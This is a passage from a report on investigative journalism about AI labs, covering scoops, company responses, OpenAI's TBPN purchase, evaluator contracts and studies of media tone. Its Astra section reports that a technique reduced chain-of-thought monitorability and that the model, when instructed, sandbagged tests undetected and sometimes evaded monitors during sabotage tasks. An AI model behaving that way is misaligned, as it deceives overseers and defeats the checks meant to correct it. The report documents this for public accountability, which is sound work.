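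| Sept 28, 2026 | The model OpenAI did not release | The Wall Street Journal | Newspaper | OpenAI confirmed it the same day |
| Oct 1, 2026 | OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers | The Wall Street Journal | Newspaper | Anonymous sources, statement from OpenAI |

Of these 20 stories, national newspapers broke nine, magazines six, Reuters two, The Information two and Vox one. Newsletters broke none of them, though the newsletter Platformer has had scoops not counted here, including its 2026 report that OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team.

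The result depends partly on which stories count as important. Many of the stories in the table led to an apology, a lawsuit or an official inquiry, which is more likely when an outlet has a large audience. If the table listed every resignation and reorganization at OpenAI, The Information would probably rank near the top. Both of its stories in the current table relied on anonymous sources, while ten of the other 18 relied at least partly on documents or public records.

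### How the specialist outlets work

The Information sells subscriptions to individuals and companies, along with databases of AI chips and data centers and charts of who reports to whom at technology companies. To make these charts, its staff need to know who works on each team, and those people are also potential sources. This helps explain why it often hears first about dismissals and internal rules. The Information also reported how OpenAI had changed its exit terms and its handling of whistleblowers' complaints.

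Platformer, written mainly by Casey Newton, mostly analyzes what others have found. In its edition about the open letter from OpenAI employees in June 2024, Newton quoted Kevin Roose's article in The New York Times and then described a pattern he had also seen at Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards and gradually cuts their funding. When some of them speak out, it breaks up the team and announces that safety is now everyone's job. The newspapers had supplied most of the facts, but a reader of any one article might have missed this pattern. Newton then linked to 16 stories from other outlets, crediting each reporter by name, and gave two addresses for tips.

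Transformer, edited by Shakeel Hashim, covers AI policy and safety, and often explains in detail technical disputes that a newspaper would cover in a paragraph. Obsolete is freelance journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter about the labs' politics and finances. 404 Media, which four former Vice journalists founded in 2023 and own, investigates technology more broadly, particularly how people misuse AI tools.

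### The Information's article on Astra

Specialist outlets do sometimes lead, as with The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, which appeared two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The article said that a technique which had improved the model's performance would also make it reveal less of its "thinking", so that people would find it harder to monitor. The information about the technique came from one anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development", according to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

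A model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, a limit researchers call its depth. To solve a hard problem, it writes intermediate results in its chain of thought and uses them in the next step. The technique in the article, called recurrent depth, runs the model's work through some of the same layers several times before the model writes anything. For example, a model with 100 layers that runs 50 of them twice does 150 layers' worth of computation in one step. This gets more out of a smaller, cheaper model, which then needs to write down fewer intermediate results. Researchers fear that with enough looping, a model could do nearly all its reasoning in "neuralese", an internal form that humans can't reliably understand.

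Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a 2023 model that could do little in one step. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki did not deny that OpenAI had used the technique. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to the post.

OpenAI's own documents supported part of the story. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published the same day as the article, promised extra chain-of-thought monitoring but did not mention recurrent depth. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra's "monitorability has decreased" compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could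 deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary text, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the full safety report, has nearly 30 pages on monitorability, including an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute.

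The Information was therefore right that Astra would be harder to monitor, though the safety overview did not attribute this to recurrent depth. Pachocki had argued that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture (how a model's layers are arranged). In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), a study by 15 researchers, supported both views. Some changes to architecture improved models' ability to reason without written notes, but so did ordinary progress in predicting text. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI had dismissed, was a co-author.

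Other writers covered the story within hours. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) told his newsletter's readers that OpenAI was about to cross a safety "redline", and credited The Information with the scoop. TechCrunch followed on September 2 with an article reproduced in Ammon News' *OpenAI’s new reasoning technique alarms AI safety experts* (2026). It quoted Buck Shlegeris, the head of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, who was "extremely concerned" but didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. By then The Information had also reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were discussing the technique.

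In Fortune's September 3 article, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, Kahn (2026) reported that Pachocki and several colleagues had criticized The Information for causing undue alarm. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn the technique was "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had relied on the agents' chains of thought to work out what happened in the Hugging Face breach. Several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

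The next day Semafor ran a short item, *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026). Its headline was more alarming than the evidence, since every AI model does some of its reasoning out of sight and Astra still wrote much of its reasoning down. On September 5, Constantin (2026) added in The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to evaluate and report how well people could monitor their models. She also explained that under the European Union's code of practice, developers file this information with the EU's AI Office.

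Transformer, TechCrunch and Fortune all credited The Information for the claim about recurrent depth, so their articles did not independently confirm it. They did make it public, because most people could not read The Information's paywalled article. Platformer's column on the subject, *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab* (Newton, 2026), was also paywalled.

### AI reporters at the larger outlets

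Larger outlets could follow the Astra story quickly because several now have reporters who cover AI full time. Kahn is Fortune's AI editor, and Forlini, who covered the October dismissals, is a senior AI reporter there. Two years earlier, Kahn had broken the story about OpenAI's promised computing power, so he already knew people who had worked on safety at the company.

Perrigo of TIME had investigated Sama's treatment of Facebook moderators 11 months before he wrote about its work for OpenAI. A reporter new to the subject would have had to learn that Sama existed, find its workers and persuade them to talk. The New York Times has several reporters on different parts of the subject, including Metz, Roose and Hill. Reuters added Horwitz to Seetharaman and Satter's coverage of OpenAI's agents after their first article. The Wall Street Journal broke two stories about OpenAI within four days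 in the autumn of 2026.

Sources often follow a reporter to a new job because they trust the person who protected their names. Horwitz took his work on Meta's chatbots from the Journal to Reuters. The table lists the result under Reuters, though the Journal had paid for some of the earlier reporting. Hao also kept covering OpenAI after profiling it for MIT Technology Review, and some of the reporting for her book first appeared in The Atlantic.

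### Who pays for the reporting

An outlet that depends on advertising needs a large audience, and few people will click on an article about recurrent depth. A subscription outlet can do well with a few thousand readers if they value the information enough. For an investor or an engineer at a rival lab, learning which technique OpenAI has used may be worth a year's subscription. The Information could therefore lead with a story about the layers of a neural network and follow it the next morning with one about OpenAI's competitors.

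Long investigations are much harder for a small outlet. A newsletter with 5,000 subscribers who each pay $100 a year brings in $500,000 a year. The New Yorker had two reporters working on its Altman investigation for 18 months. At $100,000 a year per reporter, a similar investigation would cost the newsletter $300,000, or 40% of its revenue over those 18 months. It would also need other writers to keep subscribers happy in the meantime.

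It would also need a lawyer, since an article that accuses a billionaire of lying may lead to a lawsuit. A newspaper usually has staff lawyers and insurance, but a newsletter can run out of money defending a case it would eventually have won. Peter Thiel put $10 million into the lawsuit against Gawker, equal to 20 years of the imaginary newsletter's revenue. A small outlet therefore has good reason to prefer stories it can document quickly, or to leave the riskiest ones to a larger newsroom.

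Large newsrooms have financial problems of their own. The Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026) describes how AI summaries reduce traffic to news sites by answering people's questions directly. OpenAI is funding journalism projects and paying publishers for access to their data, so some newsrooms depend partly on a company they investigate. Technology companies have often concentrated such funding where regulators were putting the most pressure on them.

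An owner's interests can also conflict with a newspaper's coverage. Jeff Bezos owns The Washington Post and is the largest shareholder of Amazon, one of the biggest data center operators. According to the Pulitzer Center, the Post has published editorials and opinion columns in favor of building more data centers, often without clearly disclosing this interest. That isn't evidence that Bezos has interfered with the paper's reporters. They broke three of the stories in the table, though all three date from 2023 and 2024.

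The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism, runs the AI Accountability Network, which supports reporters who investigate AI. Grants of this kind typically pay for travel, data analysis and months of a reporter's time. They suit investigations like those of data labelers in Kenya and the Philippines, which a freelancer can plan and budget for in an application. They are less useful for a story like The Information's, because reporters can't apply in advance for money to cover a leak.

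## How AI companies respond to critical reporting

Reporters investigating an AI company eventually send it a list of questions. Companies have responded in roughly seven ways, and often in several ways to the same story.

| Response | Example | What the company gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence or withdrawn access | OpenAI, angered by Karen Hao's profile, declined to cooperate with her book | No new quotations for critics to use | The reporter relies on other people's accounts |
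| Denial | Scale AI called late payments to labelers "exceedingly rare" | Readers may doubt the story | A document may contradict it |
| Narrow correction | Meta dropped its chatbot rules on romance with children but kept the one that allowed false information | The worst passage is gone before the public hears of it | Reporters ask about the rest |
| Apology and a changed policy | OpenAI promised not to cancel former employees' equity | Staff may trust it again | It has admitted a mistake and lost a power it had |
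| Publishing first | OpenAI described six safety incidents that no reporter had exposed | People read its wording before anyone else's | It may reveal things reporters would have missed |
| Legal pressure | OpenAI sent subpoenas to nonprofit critics | It may learn who is working with an opponent | It looks like a bully |
| Owning or favoring friendly media | OpenAI bought a talk show | A regular audience | Viewers may stop trusting the show |

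Ignoring a reporter's questions has no immediate downside for a company, and it works best when the reporter has little evidence. OpenAI did not answer Kelsey Piper's questions before Vox published her first article on its exit agreements, so readers had only her description of the contract. Five days later she published the documents, and OpenAI had lost the chance to explain them first. Refusing to cooperate has a similar drawback, because reporters can find other sources. Karen Hao conducted more than 300 interviews for her book on OpenAI without the company's help.

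A flat denial is risky if the company doesn't know what evidence the reporter has. The Washington Post could compare Scale's answer with messages in which the company's supervisors announced late payments. Carefully worded denials are harder to judge. OpenAI's first denial about its lawyers and the German wiki covered only "the incident", not the wider search that Reuters's sources had described.

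An apology has little practical effect until the company changes something in writing. On May 18, 2024, Sam Altman apologized for the threat to employees' equity, but OpenAI did not release former employees from their promises of silence until it sent them letters on May 23.

OpenAI supplies most of these examples partly because reporters have paid it the most attention, with 14 of the 20 major stories about AI labs since 2020 focusing on it. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, confirmed that the leaked chatbot rules were genuine, then disputed what they meant. Google has usually answered with a short statement. Anthropic announced some of its agents' break-ins itself, but it has faced far fewer investigations, so outsiders know less about how it behaves when a reporter has information it wants to keep private. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, can pressure reporters through his social network, X. According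 to the Pulitzer Center, X has suppressed links to other sites and suspended reporters' accounts.

### OpenAI's purchase of TBPN

On April 2, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had bought TBPN, the Technology Business Programming Network. John Coogan and Jordi Hays, both former investors and entrepreneurs, host its three-hour live talk show every weekday in the style of a sports news program. They started it in 2024, and their guests have included Mark Zuckerberg, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, and Altman.

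OpenAI bought the tech talk show TBPN for an undisclosed price. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* cites The Wall Street Journal's report that the show expected $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025 and hoped to triple that in 2026. TBPN was profitable and had no outside investors. OpenAI had just raised $122 billion, so it didn't need the show's income and planned to wind down the advertising. It was paying for an audience of people who work in technology or invest in it.

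Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, explained the company's acquisition of TBPN in a message to staff. In *OpenAI acquires TBPN*, Simo (2026) wrote that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us". She argued that because OpenAI was driving such a large technological change, it had a responsibility to help create a space for constructive conversation about AI, and that supporting a show that already did this made more sense than building one. TBPN would keep choosing its guests and making its own editorial decisions, she wrote, and the agreement explicitly protected this.

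Altman wrote on X that he didn't expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI and would probably give them things to criticize by making "occasional stupid decisions". Coogan told viewers that he and Hays could say whatever they wanted because they were live and did not have to run anything past anyone.

Hosts can still choose not to ask a question, even though a live broadcast makes it hard for an owner to cut their remarks. The rest of Simo's message gives TBPN's hosts several reasons to hold back. TBPN reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, whose job is to win over governments and the public. Simo also wanted to use the team's talent for marketing "outside of the show", so the people who interview OpenAI's executives may also help promote its products. Once the advertising ends, OpenAI will pay for everything. The hosts described the sale as "moving from commentary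 to real impact" on how people understand AI, which sounds more like advocacy than journalism.

The sale of TBPN may have changed less than the sale of a newspaper would have. TBPN was already a friendly place for executives to talk, and nobody relied on it to obtain leaked contracts. Coogan said on air that Altman had invested in his first company and that they had known each other for about 13 years.

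Axios doubted that OpenAI's competitors would still appear on a show OpenAI owns. Anyone can check this by counting the guests from Anthropic, Google and Meta before and after April 2026. If competitors stay away, the show will be less useful to viewers and probably to OpenAI too. How the hosts cover stories such as the New Yorker's investigation of Altman, published four days after the sale, also tests the promise of independence.

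Other companies have also bought or launched media outlets. Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, bought the newsletter business This Week in Fintech a month earlier. The stockbroker Robinhood launched its own outlet, Sherwood, in 2023. The gambling company Penn Entertainment bought Barstool Sports and later sold it back to its founder.

### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

In 2025, while OpenAI was fighting Elon Musk's lawsuit over its change from a nonprofit, it sent subpoenas to groups that had criticized the change. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence. That October, NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that had received one.

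Nathan Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. He wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his door with a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. OpenAI asked about Musk and also wanted Calvin's private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then co-sponsoring SB 53, which had not yet become law. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI had asked his group for its communications about the restructuring with journalists, congressional offices and former employees, among others.

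Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Musk was a competitor trying to damage OpenAI in court, and that Encode had filed a brief supporting him. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were working with Musk. Calvin and Johnston both said that Musk did not fund them.

Kwon's reason justifies part of what OpenAI asked for. American companies routinely subpoena outsiders during a lawsuit, and if a rival had secretly paid for the criticism, a court might want to know. But a list of donors and any messages to or from Musk would have answered that question. Calvin's conversations with legislators about a safety bill and the Midas Project's contacts with reporters had little to do with who funded the two groups. Calvin thought OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

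Joshua Achiam, then head of OpenAI's mission alignment team, which the company later disbanded, wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk.

OpenAI can send a subpoena at almost no cost, but a nonprofit with a handful of staff must pay a lawyer even to object to one. The request for contacts with journalists could also expose reporters' sources, because California's shield law protects reporters but not the nonprofit they talked to. A former employee who had spoken to both Johnston and a newspaper would have had reason to worry about what Johnston might have to hand over.

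### What outside evaluators may publish

Reporters can't examine unreleased models, so they often depend on outside evaluators such as METR for technical evidence. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two people familiar with the negotiations.

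The companies argue that embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab's offices and may see how it trains its models, could take trade secrets to a rival. According to Reuters, the two sides were discussing whether lab employees should watch the evaluators at work, and whether to bar anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would protect secrets but make it harder for one team to compare two labs.

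AI companies reasonably fear that reporting will expose trade secrets, but the same information can also be evidence of danger. The Information's article on OpenAI's Astra model described a technique that competitors would have liked to copy and that worried safety researchers for the same reason. A person familiar with past dealings with the labs told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

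As late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what outside evaluators published, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it reviewed and approved reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models work.

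Anthropic's description was more generous than at least one of its contracts. A week after the Reuters article, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, which it had agreed to do under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review. Anthropic used neither right, so in practice METR decided what to publish, but only because Anthropic allowed it to.

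Summaries of the Reuters article differ on another contract term. Stan writes that one contract lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, while Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) describes contracts that forbid this. The second version is more plausible, because METR's recent agreements with labs all gave the companies a say over confidential material.

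| METR's work in 2026 | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First Frontier Risk Report, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but not edit the report | METR gave each company a private report and published a joint one |
| Review of the Hugging Face breach, August | OpenAI could remove non-public information | The reviewers changed some structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments |
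| Review of part of Anthropic's risk report, October 20 | Anthropic could veto or redact anything | No redactions and minor changes of wording |
| Assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, November 5 | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could reveal that it had done so | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR's summary gives the terms for the first report, and Radar Digital describes those for the Hugging Face review. Radar Digital also names Redwood Research as METR's partner in that review. If that is right, Tomek Korbak may have had an official reason, before OpenAI dismissed him, to talk to Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt. The reviewers said that, apart from the exclusions they identified, they had left out nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

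Anthropic's terms had improved by November. On October 15, two days after the Reuters article, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), six METR staff moved into its offices and could publish their conclusions without a veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that Anthropic could still require some redactions. The Reuters article may have sped up the announcement, but it probably did not cause the change, since Amodei had made his promise in September and the talks were already progressing by October 8.

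Readers nevertheless saw less of the evidence under the better contract. The October reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they knew few secrets that Anthropic would want to remove, while the November team knew far more. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible for a report about what makes a lab's research go faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

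Conclusions are a poor substitute for evidence in a field this new. In September, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued that methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control are not yet settled. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was giving her personal views. Outsiders can rely on an auditor's approval of a company's accounts because auditors follow agreed rules, but no such rules exist for AI risk. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Because of the redactions, readers could not interpret that evidence for themselves.

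Funding can also compromise evaluators' independence. METR takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from frontier labs' employees, though the labs give it free use of their models. Anthropic is paying the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic, when it announced the arrangement, said pooled or government funding would be better. Admitting the conflict is better than hiding it, but Anthropic still chooses and pays its evaluator.

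### The companies' complaints about the press

AI companies often say that reporters publish only the leaks that make them look bad. Meta spokesman Andy Stone accused New Mexico's attorney general of "cherry-picking documents" about the company's chatbots, and OpenAI said that Musk had quoted Greg Brockman's journal selectively. The complaint can be fair, because leakers usually choose which pages to release. Reporters reply that the company has the other pages and could publish them. Meta would not give Reuters the revised version of its chatbot rules. A news outlet can answer part of the complaint by publishing the document itself, as Vox did with OpenAI's exit papers, so that readers can see the surrounding clauses.

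Companies also object when the sources are competitors, as Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and Musk all are to Altman. Journalists answer that a source with a motive may still be telling the truth, and that a reporter's job is to check. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz did this with the rumors that Musk's intermediaries were spreading about Altman. Readers can't check for themselves when an article describes a competitor only as "a person familiar with the matter."

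AI companies' complaint that reporting lacks technical context is often their fairest. Readers of The Information's article on Astra needed the figure for the model's computation that OpenAI's chief scientist gave afterwards, and Hao's mistake about the Chilean data center shows that even a careful reporter can get a unit wrong. But the company usually has the missing context, and it can't expect reporters to include what it won't tell them. Reporters sometimes cause the problem, as when Reuters would not show OpenAI the report on the German wiki before publication.

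Grants have also become a point of dispute as more newsrooms take them for AI coverage. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for reporters to work at established outlets, and some of its money has come from philanthropies that also fund work on catastrophic AI risk. Critics worry that such a funder will pick reporters who share its fears. Reporters answer that their editors, not the funders, decide what to publish. OpenAI gave the same assurance about TBPN, and readers can test both claims by checking who chooses the stories and whether the outlet discloses the money. But TBPN covers its own owner, a conflict that a reporter on a grant usually doesn't have. OpenAI also funds journalism projects, which makes it hard for AI companies to object to outside money in general.

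The investor Peter Thiel has backed The Primary, formerly called Objection, which proposes to score and rank journalists on the "rigor" of their work, according to the Pulitzer Center. Such a system could be useful if it published its method and marked down flattering articles as readily as hostile ones. Reporters have reason to doubt that The Primary will do this, since Thiel paid for the lawsuit that bankrupted Gawker.

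### Why the labs still let reporters in

Technology executives who dislike reporters' questions can now speak on podcasts instead. The technology writer Steven Levy told CJR in 2025 that after he published a book about Facebook, the company said he had done a fair job but that no one would get such access again. Mark Zuckerberg turned to podcasters, one of whom asked him where he had gone to college. Levy thought the change had not hurt Zuckerberg. The investor Marc Andreessen, who used to talk to Levy often, now has his own podcast and doesn't like to speak to journalists.

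AI companies had not gone that far when Levy spoke. He thought this was because they still wanted people to hear their side. He tells companies where his story is going, and he believes his reputation for fairness helps him get access. For an article about Microsoft's recovery, he also asked for interviews about its allegedly anticompetitive behavior, which regulators were investigating. Microsoft would not have chosen to include that material, but he thinks the balance "gives the whole package credibility".

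If Levy is right, a company gets credibility from an independent reporter that it cannot get from a talk show it owns. A viewer who knows that OpenAI pays the hosts of TBPN has less reason to believe their praise. Reporters gain from access to the company too. While sitting in on meetings at Anthropic, Levy noticed something he had not known to ask about: employees kept mentioning Claude, the company's AI model, almost as if it were a colleague. This became a theme of his profile.

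Levy visits a company to give it a fair hearing, but a visitor is unlikely to learn about an exit agreement that departing employees are not allowed to mention. A lab may also withdraw access after an article it dislikes, as OpenAI did with Hao.

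## How much of AI coverage has changed

Reporters investigate AI labs more often than they did in 2020, but nobody has shown that investigations make up a larger share of AI coverage. Of the 20 major stories about labs since 2020, 15 appeared in 2024 or later. Ordinary coverage also grew sharply. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) counted 293,729 articles on generative AI in mainstream European online media from January 2022 to July 2025, almost 7,000 a month. Even if a thousand of them had been investigations, they would make up about one in 300 articles.

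### British coverage in 2018

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) analyzed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements, which ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation. About 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, according to Nielsen. The Reuters Institute's announcement of the study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, gives the figure as a third of the articles. These measures differ because one article can quote an executive and three academics. Nielsen's version is probably right, since the factsheet also describes industry as the largest group of sources.

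J. Scott Brennen, who led the study, pointed out that newsrooms had been cutting specialist science and technology reporters. He said journalists rarely questioned whether AI was the best way to solve the problem a company wanted to address.

### What later studies found

Coverage in 2025 was still more positive than negative. In *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, the media-monitoring company Carma reports that 57% of the 12,000 articles it studied from 37 markets were positive. Optimism peaked around model launches, conferences and big investments, much as technology coverage had peaked around product launches before 2017.

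Three Danish journalists got a similar result by hand. For *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) read 1,189 articles from 2025 and kept the 498 about AI in Danish companies. They judged 47% positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative. They judged tone by the headline and subheading, so they would have counted a skeptical article with a cheerful headline as positive.

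North American news is more negative than news from other regions, but it is less negative about AI than about other subjects. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two language models to identify the moral and tone of 8,924 articles about AI from four regions. They estimated that a North American article had a 33% chance of being negative, compared with 13 to 15% elsewhere. When they ran the same test on 4,000 articles that were not mainly about AI, the North American figure was 41%. North American outlets were also 15 percentage points more likely than other outlets to tell a cautionary story about AI, but the gap shrank to five points once the researchers accounted for tone.

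Tone also varies with the people a reporter quotes. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, had three graduate students code 208 articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal in the year to June 2022. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product, 71% emphasized benefits, compared with 12% of those that cited nobody with a stake. Among the 32 articles that cited a former company employee, 56% emphasized costs. Some of the more critical articles mentioned Timnit Gebru.

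The sources may not have caused the difference, since a reporter who already suspects a problem will look for former employees. Some journalists also criticized a product in their own words. About a fifth of the articles that cited only people with a stake still emphasized drawbacks.

Barakat (2024) argues in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* that technology companies' employees crowd out other sources. In The New York Times's AI coverage from January to March 2024, 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society groups.

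| Study | Sample | Industry's presence | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six UK outlets, eight months | Nearly 60% of articles about products and announcements, 33% of sources from industry | Often uncritical, no percentage |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles, three US newspapers, July 2021 to June 2022 | 75% of articles cited someone at a company | 46% mostly benefits, 37% mostly costs |
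| Piper and Pearman | 8,924 articles, 12 outlets in four regions, January 2022 to September 2024 | Not measured | 33% negative in North America, 13 to 15% elsewhere |
| Barakat | The New York Times, January to March 2024 | 67% of people quoted | Not measured |
| Carma | 12,000 articles, 37 markets, 2025 | Chief executives were 43% of top commentators | 57% positive |
| Vestergaard and colleagues | 498 Danish articles, 2025 | 33% of articles about companies' strategy and positioning | 47% positive, 21% negative |

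These figures don't form a trend. The New York Times's 67% is double the British 33%, but it comes from one American newspaper over three months. A high share of industry sources also doesn't prove that a newspaper is repeating what companies want it to say. For example, the people who told Fortune that OpenAI had withheld promised computing power included technology workers.

### What counting articles can't show

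None of these studies counts investigations. To do that, researchers would have to follow the same outlets for several years, read each article, and record whether it contained information the company had not released and how the reporter got it. A study such as *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, which analyzed 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, can track subjects and tone but not where the information came from.

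An article's tone is a poor guide to how much investigation went into it. A column predicting that AI will destroy civilization is very negative but needs no reporting. An article about the word "safely" disappearing from OpenAI's tax return might count as neutral, though it contains evidence that readers can check.

Frightening coverage can suit AI companies. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The researchers found less hype than critics of the press had assumed. All three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change but also treated its arrival as inevitable. João Magalhães, one of the researchers, thinks journalists therefore gave little space to people who wanted to resist the technology and "ended up serving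 the interests of Big Tech".

Counting articles also gives each one the same weight. Vox's two main articles on OpenAI's exit agreements would be a tiny share of the thousands published that month, but they led the company to release former employees from a lifelong ban on criticizing it. Hundreds of articles about the voice feature OpenAI launched the same week had no comparable effect.

Investigations also name the people responsible, while general coverage often does not. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal attributed responsibility for generative AI's ethical problems to society more often than to individuals. Vox, by contrast, reported whose signatures were on OpenAI's documents.

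### How far journalists think coverage has come

Sam Harnett, a former technology reporter for a San Francisco radio station, has written about how the press helped companies like Uber grow. He told WNYC Studios in 2024 that when AI coverage took off, he thought, "Here we go again." Reporters were again writing about their own experiences with a new product and interviewing its makers without challenging them.

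Julia Angwin, who founded the news site Proof News, gave the same program two examples of coverage that relied on companies' claims. Reporters repeated OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. OpenAI had compared the model with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed before. About a year after the claim, a researcher published a paper that used a more typical group and put the model in the 48th percentile. Journalists also wrote about Devin, an AI programmer, based on its maker's videos. A software developer then repeated one of the tasks in 36 minutes and noticed from the timestamps that Devin had taken more than six hours.

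According to Angwin, WIRED replied to her criticism by arguing that the technology would improve. It did, very quickly, but readers in early 2024 wanted to know what Devin could do then. A reporter could have checked the timestamps before publishing.

Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, thinks the main thing missing from AI coverage is "follow-up reporting" after a launch, according to Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*. Reporters rarely check whether a product worked or whether anyone adopted it, because by then companies have released something else. Porto also blames newsrooms' finances, which make it hard to assign people to longer projects. British technology journalists described similar pressures in the 2020 interview study.

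Other people see real improvement. Vicsek and colleagues conclude that American newspapers tended "to adopt a cautious tone" even before ChatGPT, and that disappointment with AI was more common in their articles than hype. Steven Levy told CJR that he doesn't think AI is overhyped, since anyone who tries a large language model can see how much it can do. A reporter can therefore be right to treat a new model as important and still fail to check a claim about it.

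The stronger evidence of change is that some journalists are now employed to investigate and have the time to do it. The Pulitzer Center has a senior AI editor and a fellowship for reporters who hold AI to account, according to its *The AI Stories We Tell—and the Ones We Don’t* (2026). Several large outlets have full-time AI reporters, and two Reuters journalists won a Pulitzer Prize for investigating Meta.

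But some of the people in these jobs are not satisfied either. Joanna Kao, the Pulitzer Center's editor, said at an event in March 2026 that journalists still use "AI" as a catch-all without explaining which technology they mean. According to *The AI stories we tell* (2026), a report on the event, she thinks this matters because companies benefit when jargon keeps the public away from the details.

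Both sides can be right because they are mostly describing different journalists. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz had 18 months to investigate Sam Altman, while a reporter covering a model launch may have only an afternoon. Investigating AI labs has become an established specialty in a few well-funded newsrooms, but there is little evidence that it has changed the routine coverage most people read.

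### Why OpenAI gets most of the scrutiny

OpenAI was the main subject of 14 of the 20 major stories, and its fame explains only part of this. To test whether AI models play down their own makers' controversies, Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, collected New York Times articles from April 2024 to April 2026 and popular links from the same period on Hacker News, a site where programmers share news. They had a language model score how much each item could damage a company's reputation. The table compares their figures with the list of major stories.

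| Company | Articles and links | Average reputational risk, out of 10 | Major stories since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 775 | 3.7 | 14 |
| Google | 755 | 3.9 | 2 |
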